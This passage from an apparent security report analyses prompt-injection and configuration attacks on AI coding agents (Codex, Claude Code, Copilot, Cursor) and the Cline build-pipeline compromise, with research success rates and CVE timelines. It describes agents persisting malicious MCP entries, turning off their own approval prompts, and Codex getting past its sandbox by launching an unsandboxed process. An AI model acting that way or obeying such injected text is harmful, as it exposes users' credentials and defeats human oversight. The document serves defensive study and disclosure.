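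It is also unclear how many people are exposed. Forever says that about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Its customers buy monitoring for agents, so they probably use agents more than most companies do. Elsewhere on the same page, Forever says that half of companies have employees who use such agents at all. The two figures are consistent only if nearly every company with agents also runs one in Downloads.

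In its own tests, Forever put the attacker's file in the Downloads folder of an isolated virtual machine and gave Codex an ordinary task. Codex ignores instruction files in folders it doesn't trust, but Markovic explains that a user's earlier work in Downloads is enough to make that folder trusted. Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package once.

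The file made the change persist by having Codex register a new MCP server in Codex's configuration. The command for starting this "server" installed the package. Agent programs start their listed servers automatically, so the attacker's command no longer depended on the model following instructions. The configuration also applies to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the command, whichever project the user opened. Deleting AGENTS.md would not undo this. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), a German report on the case, adds that Codex's sandbox blocked the network access that the installation needed. Codex got around this by starting another process with the sandbox and approvals switched off.

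For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file with instructions to save a settings change that would send the agent's traffic through the attacker's server, which the file described as the company's internal gateway. Claude Code sends the user's login token with each request to the model, so the attacker's server received the token. Forever then used the captured token with Anthropic's real service, which accepted it as the user's.

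The redirection also gives the attacker control over the replies. Claude Code acts on whatever tool requests the replies contain, so in the next session the attacker's server could send its own. Claude Code saved the setting in about half of the attempts. It normally asks a person to approve such a change, and it often refuses changes that look wrong. According to KIberblick, the researchers got code to run within the same session in about a fifth of attempts.

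The redirection is in one folder's settings, so it doesn't affect every project as the change to Codex does, but the stolen token isn't limited to that folder. The success rates don't show which agent is safer, because a criminal wrote one file, Forever wrote the other, and the files contained different instructions. Markovic does report that the researchers found Claude much harder to fool.

Claude Code also reads instruction files in parent folders, so someone who unpacks a harmless project inside Downloads and starts Claude Code there may load a file planted in Downloads itself. According to KIberblick, Claude Code has done this with files named AGENTS.md since September 2026, as long as Downloads contains no CLAUDE.md.

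Forever says there is nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, because both agents did what their makers built them to do. That seems too strong, because the makers could change the design, for example by having the agents ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder or by preventing an agent from editing its own configuration. No fix has followed, and KIberblick found no statement from either company.

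Criminals have also used instruction files in repositories. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a worm that planted an always-active rules file in a real project. The file contained an instruction to run the worm's setup script.

### How often agents obey

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement in *Your AI, My Shell*. They built AIShellJack, a test system with 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. They took five popular rules files from a public collection, added one malicious instruction at a time and paired each file with a suitable open-source project. The system then opened the project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, prompted the agent to do a routine clean-up of the code and recorded every command it ran.

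The attack success rate ranged from 41.1%, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 84.1%, for Cursor with its automatic choice of model. Several features of the design matter for reading these numbers:

- Both programs ran commands without asking. Liu and colleagues say that many developers work this way, but a person who reads approval prompts would have stopped some of the attacks.
- A run counted as a success if the agent's commands matched even part of the expected one. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 90% of the successes had carried out the whole action.
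- Some of the "attacks" were mild. Listing the computer's environment variables is something that intruders do, and so do developers. Commands for exploring the system worked 91.1% of the time, and commands for sending data out 55.6%.
- They ran each test once.

The wording of the injection mattered far more than the wording of the developer's request. In a smaller test with 20 malicious instructions, between 15 and 19 worked when the rules file presented the command as a compulsory first step, whatever the developer asked for and even if the request didn't mention the file. If the only justification given was debugging, none worked, and with almost no framing, one did.

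Liu and colleagues also tested a way around approval prompts. They injected instructions for the agent to write the malicious commands into the project's main program file, and the agent did so in 277 of 314 tests. A developer who later ran the program would have run those commands too.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a follow-up article about AIShellJack, concludes that the weakness is a "fundamental architectural flaw", because the attacks worked on every program and model tested. This fits David C's argument that models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. But the success rates are for products from mid-2025, and newer models behave differently.

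In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested four models in the files of a fictional software engineer. They planted three kinds of instruction, gave the agent a harmless task and ran each combination ten times.

| Model and agent program | Add code that reads and prints the user's private key | Install a package version with known security holes | Recommend a particular credit card |
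|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The columns aren't exactly comparable, because only the instruction about the key was in the main instruction file, while the other two were in notes that file refers to. Ten runs also give only a rough rate. The two stronger models never added the obviously harmful code that exposed the key, but they usually installed the outdated package, which a real project file might well ask for. GPT-5.2 scored 0% for the package, but it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md and left the installation to the user, so the score isn't a sign of caution.

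A model can refuse to follow a planted instruction and still leave it in the file. In a longer version of the test that ran several sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 never followed the instruction about the key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. A colleague who later opened the project with a weaker model would be exposed to it. GPT-5.2 deleted the instruction every time, and GPT-5.5 did so in eight of ten sequences. Haiku 4.5 added the malicious code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. Gadgil and colleagues think the model became less suspicious once the project contained a file with that code.

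Recent studies have also tested skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), attacks through skills succeeded 41.8% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.5 and 48.4% against Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, but the rate was low against Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Attackers don't need a strong model to write such files. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) found that descriptions written by Llama-3-8B, a small and fairly old open model, were among the most effective, although it counted a run as a success even if the agent only showed an intention to run the command.

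The 84% rate from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how a current model will respond to a crude injected instruction. But rates of 80% or more still occur in 2026 when the instruction looks like routine maintenance, both in the package test and in Forever's experiments with Codex.

### A repository with no visible payload

All of these attacks leave a file that someone could in principle read and reject. Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, demonstrated an attack that leaves much less to find. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) dates the demonstration to June 2026.

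A developer clones a repository and asks Claude Code to set up the project. Claude Code follows the repository's ordinary setup notes until a step fails with an error message that suggests a command to fix it. Claude Code runs the command, as it would for any other setup error. The command starts a script that fetches a short text from a DNS record (an entry in the system that computers use to look up internet addresses) and executes it. This opens a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the developer's machine, with access to the credentials stored there.

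The researchers told SecurityWeek that this connection is "three indirection steps away" from anything Claude Code evaluated. The harmful text is never in the repository, and the attacker can change it at any time without a new commit, so a reviewer might inspect the project while the record is still harmless. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could spread the link through job posts, tutorials or messages. The chain uses no conventional software vulnerability, as OffSeq's *0DIN* points out, so there is no single bug for a vendor to fix.

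A reviewer who reads the script closely can see that it runs whatever it fetches, and may reject the project for that reason. But many legitimate setup scripts also download and run things, and reading the script can't show what the record will contain later.

Presenting malicious text as an error message probably makes an attack much more likely to succeed. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical malicious text in different places. As part of a debugging document, it succeeded 8.9% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As an error message returned by the agent's own action, it succeeded 93.3% and 97.8% of the time. The document wasn't an instruction file that agents load at the start, so its low success rates are weak evidence about AGENTS.md. The error-message results are a problem for any defence that only checks files, because a program can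 produce the message while the agent is running, after a reviewer has approved everything in the repository.

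## Settings files that widen what an agent may do

Unlike an instruction file, a settings file takes effect without the model's cooperation. An attacker who can't edit one directly may still be able to get the agent to edit it through injected text. The injection only has to work once, by getting the model to change a setting that controls approvals. After that, the agent's actions go through without an approval prompt.

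### Copilot could turn off its own prompts

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, could create and change files in the open project without asking. In *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes finding that a single line in one of those files, the project's settings file, switched off every confirmation in Copilot. The feature was experimental, but the ordinary version of VS Code included it.

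The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker puts injected text where Copilot will read it, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. Copilot reads the text during an ordinary task and adds the line to the settings file, creating the file if necessary.
3. The setting takes effect immediately.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command, and no prompt appears.

Rehberger's first command only opened a calculator. A later one connected the computer to a server from which an attacker could control it.

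According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, VS Code saved edits to disk before the developer could review them. The editor showed each change with buttons to keep or undo it, but the "keep" button did nothing, and any program watching the file could already act on the new version. In the post, a GitHub researcher used this delay in a different attack. Text in a GitHub issue got Copilot to change the command that starts an MCP server, and VS Code reloaded the configuration and ran the new command before the researcher could respond.

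Both attacks needed a model that would follow injected text. The GitHub researcher misled GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant. Some newer models are much harder to fool, but an injection that succeeds lets the attacker take every action that previously needed the user's approval.

The flaw was that Copilot could edit the settings file that controlled its approval prompts. Those prompts are partly a safeguard for when someone has fooled the model, and they can't serve that purpose if the model can turn them off. It was reasonable to let Copilot edit project files without asking, since approving every edit is tiresome, and to let a project have its own settings, since it may well need them. Together, they let Copilot go from editing project files to doing almost anything the developer could do.

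Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, was published on 12 August as CVE-2025-53773, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12 as affected, although Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a different program. On 25 August, GitHub wrote that compulsory confirmation for edits to sensitive files had reached the preview edition of VS Code and would come to the regular edition soon. That broader protection therefore probably arrived after the fix for this attack.

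Several researchers found the weakness independently, which fits Rehberger's view that designers should catch it easily when they think through possible attacks. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the confirmation for sensitive edits offers no guarantee about changes made by commands or other tools, and that modes with automatic approval can bypass it.

### Other agents' settings in the same folder

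Many developers use more than one agent on a project, and the agents' settings are often stored together in the project folder. Rehberger points out that one agent could therefore add allowed commands or MCP servers to another's configuration.

Suppose a developer at the parcel company uses both Copilot and Claude Code. Copilot might ask for approval before it changes its own settings but treat Claude Code's as ordinary project files. Injected text could then get Copilot to add a hook to .claude/settings.json, and Claude Code would run the hook. The attacker would not have to fool the model in Claude Code, so training that model to resist injections would not prevent the attack.

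Claude Code's private settings file could be a particularly good target. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, Claude Code saves a developer's standing approvals in .claude/settings.local.json. As long as the file stays out of version control, Claude Code treats its rules as the developer's own. This check is a reasonable way to tell a developer's file from one that came with the repository, but it doesn't show which program wrote the file. If Copilot added an allow rule to the file, Claude Code would have no obvious way to distinguish it from one the developer had approved. The new rule could apply within the same session.

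Agent makers can partly protect each other's files. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists .vscode, the folder with the settings from Rehberger's attack, as one of the sensitive folders that an agent can write to without a prompt only in the most permissive mode. But a maker can list only the folders it knows about, and new agents keep adding more.

### What one changed line allows

Suppose the parcel company uses a version of Claude Code older than 2.1.257, which lets a repository's settings file select any permission mode. Its developers work in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions. Someone then changes one line in .claude/settings.json so that new sessions start in bypassPermissions mode.

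| Action | Needs approval before the change | Needs approval after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | No | No |
| Edit the website's source code | Yes | No |
| Edit Claude Code's own settings file | Yes | No |
| Install a package | Yes | No |
| Upload the customer list to an outside server | Yes | No |
| Delete the developer's home folder | Yes | Yes |

The authorisation scope has grown from one of these six actions to five. The agent's tools are the same as before, and so are the passwords and access tokens on the developer's computer. Claude Code could already have uploaded the customer list if a developer had said yes. The change removed the need to ask. If the company checked only which tools and credentials the agent had, it would find nothing different. (A change to a cloud role is another matter, since it adds to what the credentials themselves allow.)

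Anthropic kept the prompt in the last row as a safeguard against the model's mistakes. The prompt appears for commands that would delete the home folder or the whole disk. A script that empties the customer database would run without it.

Deny rules still apply in bypassPermissions mode, so if the company has one against pushing code to the public repository, Claude Code will block the push. But in this mode the agent can edit its own settings without asking, so injected text could get it to delete the deny rule and then push. A rule in the company's central settings would be harder to remove.

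The middle column would look different for many current users, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on all plans in version 2.1.283. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe or outside the request, though Anthropic says this doesn't guarantee safety. Most actions no longer need a person's approval, so the authorisation scope is already large before anyone tampers with a file. Whether this is more dangerous than Manual mode depends on how accurately the second model identifies actions it should block, and on how carefully people read approval prompts when they see dozens a day.

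### Claude Code and three routes that bypassed the model

*Caught in the Hook* (2026), by Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu of the security vendor Check Point, describes three attacks on Claude Code that, unlike the attacks on Copilot, don't require deceiving the model. It examines how a repository's .claude/settings.json can harm a developer who clones the repository and starts Claude Code there.

For the first route, Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote a hook that ran a shell command at startup to open a calculator. Claude Code showed its trust dialog, which mentioned that it might execute files "with your permission". They took this to mean that Claude Code would ask again before running anything, as it did for ordinary shell commands. When they accepted, the calculator opened at once. An attacker could have used any other command, and the session would have looked normal.

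Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, which also covered the commands that start a project's MCP servers. This made it harder to trick users into accepting, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to avoid needing their approval. They found two settings that approve MCP servers in advance, one for all servers on the project's list and one for servers by name. Teams use these so that new colleagues don't have to approve every server themselves. But the settings could go in the repository's settings file, so whoever wrote the server list could also approve it. This time the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog, before they had answered it.

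The third route exposed the user's API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic. A project's settings file can set environment variables, including the one that determines where Claude Code sends its requests. Donenfeld and Vanunu pointed it at their own computer to watch the traffic, and saw that Claude Code sent several requests before they had answered the trust dialog, each containing their full API key. If an attacker's repository set the variable to the attacker's address, a developer would give away the key by starting Claude Code in the folder, even if they then declined to trust it.

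A stolen Anthropic API key can expose colleagues' files as well as run up charges. Customers can group their keys into a workspace with shared file storage, where each key gives access to files uploaded with the others. The service blocks direct downloads of uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by having Claude make a copy, which they could download. They regard the download restriction as more a design choice than a security boundary, and they don't list a fix.

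Anthropic had fixed all three routes before Check Point published them on 25 February 2026.

| Route | Reported | Fixed | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup hooks (GitHub advisory, no CVE number) | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | The trust dialog gives a clearer warning |
| Pre-approved MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | Servers can't start before the user approves them, whatever the repository's settings |
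| Changed service address (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | Claude Code sends no API requests until the user accepts the dialog |

Claude Code versions 1.0.111 and later fix the second flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), and versions 2.0.65 and later fix the third, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026). Claude Code updates automatically unless the user has chosen manual updates.

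Claude Code read its configuration and acted on it, so none of these attacks had to deceive a model. In the second and third routes, Claude Code acted before the user had typed a request. Researchers' attack success rates for tool descriptions and instruction files therefore don't measure this kind of risk.

The settings can also still do most of what they could before the fixes. Hooks still run once the user accepts the dialog. A changed service address can still work too, as Forever Security showed in an October 2026 experiment, although the researchers had to persuade the agent to save the setting. Anthropic mainly changed the order of events and the wording of the warning, so the protection depends heavily on how the user answers one dialog.

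Donenfeld and Vanunu describe several ways to get such a file onto a developer's machine. An attacker could hide it in a pull request that also contains useful code, publish an attractive project and wait for people to clone it, or use a stolen employee account to add it to a company's internal repository. They argue that reviewers tend to see configuration as a description of the project and check it less closely than code.

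### Cursor and a new server entry

A flaw in Cursor combined features of both cases. An attacker first had to deceive the model, as with Copilot, but the command then ran because of an entry in the list of MCP servers. Abu (2025) described the flaw in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, written for Aim Labs, whose parent company sells protection for AI agents.

In the demonstration, the user had connected Cursor to the messaging service Slack. An attacker posted a message in a public channel, and when the user asked Cursor to summarise recent messages, the text injected through that message got Cursor to propose a new entry in its server list. Cursor saved the proposed edit to disk before the user accepted or rejected it, and it started new servers without asking, so it ran the attacker's command even if the user rejected the edit.

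MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-54135, describes a narrower flaw. Cursor required approval to change an existing configuration file of this type, but not to create one. If that is right, a project with no server list was more exposed than one with a list. The two accounts may not describe exactly the same behaviour, since Abu's list was in the user's home folder and MITRE's is in the project.

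Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a fix the next day. Abu names 1.3 as the first safe version and MITRE names 1.3.9, so 1.3.9 is the safer choice. MITRE's entry also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation of the flaw. CISA recorded none for the numbered Copilot and Claude Code flaws either, but it made each assessment within about a day of publication, so the assessments don't rule out later attacks.

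### The limits of a trust dialog

A trust dialog only helps if the program waits for the answer. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another case in which Claude Code did not wait. Plugins for Yarn, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, could run a project's code before the user accepted the dialog. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.39.

MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Code skipped the trust dialog if the repository's settings selected bypassPermissions. Claude Code read the permission mode from those settings before it decided whether to show the dialog. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53, and MITRE published the entry, CVE-2026-33068, on 20 March 2026.

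Even a dialog without such bugs protects users only if they understand what they are agreeing to. Claude Code's dialog now lists the allow rules and extra folders that the project's settings would grant, which is a real improvement on a general warning. But even a short list can mislead. A rule that lets the agent run the project's tests looks harmless, but the tests are in the same repository, so an attacker who controls it can put malicious code in them.

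The dialog can also cover too much at once. Microsoft explains that trusting a project in VS Code allows its MCP servers to start without a further prompt. The alternative is restricted mode, which disables the Copilot chat extension. A developer who wants Copilot's help in understanding an unfamiliar project therefore has a strong reason to trust the project first. Claude Code asks separately about a project's MCP servers, which gives the developer one more prompt to answer.

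Claude Code normally records trust for a whole repository, so a settings file that arrives in a later update lands in a folder the developer has already trusted. When a script starts Claude Code in non-interactive mode, the trust dialog never appears. If the user hasn't trusted the project, Claude Code then holds back the project's allow rules but not its hooks. Anthropic advises users to decide beforehand what an unfamiliar repository may run.

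Above all, the trust dialog covers only the project, and malicious text may come from outside it. In the Copilot and Cursor attacks, the developer could have been working on their own code, with every reason to trust it. The injected text came from an issue or a Slack message, and the agent changed the settings afterwards, so even a perfectly designed trust dialog wouldn't have stopped either attack.

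### Which settings should a repository control?

Teams have good reasons to keep settings in the repository. If each developer at the parcel company had to add their own rule against pushing to the public repository, it would protect only those who remembered to add it, and new colleagues would have to set up their tools themselves. Shared allow rules can also reduce the number of permission prompts, and people may read the remaining ones more carefully. Banning repository settings would therefore make some teams less safe.

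Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts the trust dialog, but it applies deny rules immediately because they can only limit the agent. This is sensible, since a hostile deny rule is mostly a nuisance. Hooks don't fit this distinction well, because a hook can restrict the agent by blocking changes to production files, but it is also a program that can do whatever the developer's account can.

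The order of precedence can also work against a cautious user. In Claude Code, shared project settings override the user's personal ones. Anthropic warns that turning off all hooks in personal settings doesn't fully protect the user, because a repository can turn them back on. To prevent this, the user has to turn hooks off on the command line when starting the session. For a few other security settings, Claude Code uses the stricter value whichever file it comes from. The reason for this difference is unclear, since a user who turns hooks off everywhere probably has other people's repositories in mind.

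At least three kinds of setting seem too dangerous for a repository to control:

- **Whether anyone checks the agent's actions.** Claude Code now ignores a project file that selects auto mode or bypassPermissions. It accepted bypassPermissions from any file until version 2.1.257, well after the version that fixed the skipped dialog.
- **Where credentials go.** A company that sends its agents' traffic through its own server has a legitimate reason to change the service address, but it can do so in settings that it manages centrally. Anthropic already ignores most project settings for exporting telemetry (data about how people use the program), and an API key is usually worth more to a thief.
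- **Whether the user has already agreed.** A repository that can approve its own servers makes the approval meaningless, as the second attack on Claude Code showed.

A repository probably shouldn't control what users see when they make a choice either. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, ignores labels for the model selection menu if they are set in project files, "so a repository you clone can't relabel the picker". This restriction is a little odd, since a repository can still supply a hook that runs any command. Hooks are probably allowed because teams get much more use from sharing them than from sharing menu labels.

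Commands that start programs are the hardest settings to make rules for, because they are both the most useful to share and the most dangerous. One compromise is to let a repository propose a command and have the agent program show the user exactly what would run. Since version 2.1.246, Claude Code has done part of this when a user moves a running session into an untrusted folder. The trust prompt lists the hooks and helper commands that the folder's settings would activate. This helps a developer who has the time and knowledge to read shell commands, but a hook that just starts a script in the repository will look ordinary unless the developer opens the script.

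## Agent workflows in build pipelines: the Cline case

In a build pipeline, nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so whoever writes the workflow file has to decide in advance what the agent may do. In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, gave an agent in their pipeline too much freedom, and eight weeks later somebody published an unauthorised version of their software.

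### What a workflow file decides

GitHub Actions is GitHub's build pipeline service. Microsoft (2026) explains that a new pull request or comment can start a workflow. Each job in the workflow runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, which may hold access tokens and publishing credentials as well as the code.

For an ordinary job, such as running the tests, the file lists the commands. If the job runs an agent, the model chooses the commands, and the file sets the conditions under which it chooses them. It is a script, because it determines when the agent starts and what task it gets. It is also a grant of authority, because it determines which tools and secrets the agent has. These were the settings for the agent that Cline's maintainers added on 21 December 2025 to sort and answer new issues:

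| Setting | Cline's choice | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any new issue, from anyone with a GitHub account | A stranger could start the agent |
| Prompt | A request to act as first responder, with the issue's title inserted | A stranger wrote part of the prompt |
| Tools | Shell commands, reading and editing files, web access | The agent could run any program on the runner |
| Secrets | An Anthropic API key, and a GitHub token that could read code and write to issues | The agent couldn't change the code or publish a release directly |

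The agent was Claude Code, which ran through an action (a ready-made workflow step) that Anthropic publishes. By default, only people with write access to the repository can trigger it. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), the action's documentation from a month before Cline's workflow, calls the setting that removes this restriction "a significant security risk" and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. But according to Tenki, a company that sells automated code review, Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage used this setting, and other projects copied it. It is unknown whether Cline's maintainers did too.

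### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an outsider could get from the title of an issue to the credentials that Cline's maintainers used to publish their software:

1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title contains an instruction to install a certain package, presented as a necessary step before triage.
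2. The agent installs the package, which runs the attacker's code on the runner. The model never sees this code.
3. The code fills the repository's build cache with junk until GitHub deletes the legitimate entries. It then stores altered files under the names that the nightly release job will look for.
4. The nightly job restores the altered files, and the attacker's code runs again, this time in a job that holds the publishing credentials.

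A build cache stores files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, jobs share caches by branch, even across workflows. The triage job didn't need the cache, but it could write to it, and the release job would run what it found there. Someone who reviewed only the triage workflow file would not have seen this connection. They would have seen a weak GitHub token and one API key, and might reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a large bill from Anthropic.

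The nightly job published test versions, and Cline's production release job didn't use the cache. This separation gave little protection because the two jobs had equivalent credentials. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two catalogues of editor extensions, issue tokens to a publisher rather than for a single extension, and Cline used one publisher for both the nightly and production versions. On npm, both versions belonged to the same package. An attacker who stole a token from the nightly job could therefore publish a production release to millions of users.

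Khan tested the first two steps in a copy of Cline's repository with his own API key, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. He worked out the later steps from Cline's public workflow files and his earlier research on cache poisoning, including a tool he had already used successfully against other projects. He showed that a stranger could run code in the triage job and gave good reasons to think the remaining steps would work.

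### The disclosure and the release

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline's maintainers removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes, stopped using the cache in jobs with publishing credentials, and began replacing those credentials.

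The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. He passed this on, and Cline's team replied on 11 February that it had replaced all the credentials. But Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the team had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

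On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the maintainers released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, so the bad version was live for about eight hours. Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous version only by an install script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The more popular VS Code extension was unaffected.

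### How the token was stolen

Someone published the release with a stolen npm token, but how they got the token is less certain. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done with the triage agent and then discusses the use of the token, but it does not state that anyone used the agent to steal the token.

The most detailed reconstruction is *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), which Michael Bargury put together from public GitHub records with the help of an AI tool. Bargury found that on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's publication, the account "glthub-actions" (with an l in place of the first i) had opened an issue in Cline's real repository with an injection in the title. The wording closely resembled that of Khan's tests. Khan confirmed that his test repository had been public until recently, so the attacker probably found the method there.

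Khan separately noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind his own cache-poisoning tool can leave behind. He thinks somebody poisoned the cache, but regards the triage agent only as the most obvious way in.

This evidence is fairly consistent. Bargury has high confidence in the account's role, but the attacker's scripts are gone, and no public record shows the token leaving the nightly job. Bargury also says the theft happened in the same minute the issue appeared, which can't be right if the attacker used the cache, because the attacker would have had to wait almost a day for the next nightly run.

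Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the impression that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. Snyk sells security products and has a partnership with Cline. The release did come eight days later, but the triage workflow had been removed long before then. If the token was stolen through that workflow, the theft happened before the disclosure or within half an hour after it. Khan's decision to publish therefore probably didn't cause the theft, and it did get the flaw fixed. His public test repository may have done more harm, although Cline's workflow file was public too.

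The motive is also a guess. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point, because the payload was harmless and the same account had just targeted a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters.

### About 4,000 downloads

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports approximately 4,000 downloads, which some accounts of the case describe as installations. It was written for StepSecurity, which sells tools for detecting compromised releases. Not every download is an installation on a developer's computer, because build machines download packages afresh for each run and security scanners download them for inspection. The number of people who ended up with OpenClaw is unknown and could be far below 4,000.

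How much harm it did them is also disputed. The official advisory rates the severity as low and describes OpenClaw as legitimate software. Likhith calls it a particularly dangerous payload because it has broad access to the computer and can keep running in the background. Likhith also points to a serious flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected versions before 2026.1.29, and the script installed the latest version. Snyk notes that nobody used OpenClaw to attack users in this case. The low rating seems fair for what happened on 17 February, but it understates the risk of a stolen credential that could have been used to deliver any payload.

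### Breaking the chain

Each link depended on a choice that the maintainers could have made differently.

| Link | Change that would have broken it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger starts the agent | Let only people with write access trigger it | GitHub lets owners set rules on who may trigger workflows |
| The agent runs the stranger's code | Give it no shell or editing tools | Cline removed the agent and says that any successor will be read-only, with no shell |
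| The triage job alters files that the release job runs | Keep the release job away from shared caches | GitHub made the cache read-only for jobs that outsiders can trigger |
| The thief keeps a working token | Use short-lived credentials and revoke the old tokens | Cline now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials |

Restricting the trigger is the simplest change, but it defeats much of the purpose, because a triage agent exists to handle issues filed by strangers. Even if a maintainer started the agent by hand for each issue, it would still read a stranger's text.

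Restricting the tools interferes less with the agent's work, because an agent that sorts issues only has to read them, look things up in the code and add a label or a comment, none of which requires a shell. But reading tools can still leak secrets. Microsoft found that Anthropic's action removed credentials from the environment in which the agent ran shell commands, but not from the one in which it read files. Injected text, presented as a compliance review, got Claude to read out the API key without its first few characters, so that GitHub's scanner for leaked keys didn't recognise it. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. In Cline's case, an attacker limited to this method might have stolen the API key but could not have altered the cache.

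Separating the caches would have given the best protection for the effort. It adds a few minutes of build time per release, and Khan argues that integrity matters more than speed there. GitHub also recommends, in the documentation for its code scanner, avoiding caches in sensitive jobs such as releases. Many maintainers will never read that page, so GitHub's change to the default in June 2026 matters more. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a job that outsiders can trigger may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. A triage job like Cline's could no longer plant anything there, even if its owners didn't know about the problem.

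The triage and release jobs shared more than the cache. To separate them properly, the release job must never run anything the triage job could have written, and the two must share no credentials. Khan also recommends separating test releases from production releases, with a different publisher and package name for each. An attacker who broke into the nightly job could then publish only a malicious nightly version.

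Short-lived credentials need more care than the table suggests. With trusted publishing, npm accepts releases from a particular workflow, which gets a credential that soon expires. An attacker who got code into the release job could still publish something while the job runs. But they couldn't save the credential for later, whereas the thief in this case apparently held the token for at least a week.

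Cline's team presents trusted publishing as a change made after the incident, but Likhith says that all earlier legitimate releases had already used it. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, from another security company, Endor Labs, also describes a long-lived token that bypassed an existing trusted process. Both accounts could be true if the maintainers had adopted trusted publishing for normal releases but left an old token in place.

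GitHub, which owns npm, also introduced staged publishing in May 2026, an option that holds a new version until a person approves it with a second factor. Version 12 of npm, announced in June, blocks install scripts unless the user approves them. This would have stopped version 2.3.0 of Cline from installing OpenClaw. It would also have hindered the second step of Khan's attack, in which the agent installs the package, although an agent with a shell can run harmful code in many other ways.

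Only the first part of this chain involved a language model. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) describes a very similar attack from December 2024 on Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. The attackers put a command in a branch name, and a workflow ran it by pasting the name into a shell command. They then poisoned the cache, so the project's own release job built two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. They uploaded two more versions with an unrevoked token. In Cline's pipeline, the entry point was an agent instead of a pasted branch name. That is arguably worse, because there is a known fix for pasting a name into a shell command, but the agent has to read issue titles to do its job.

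### Comment and Control

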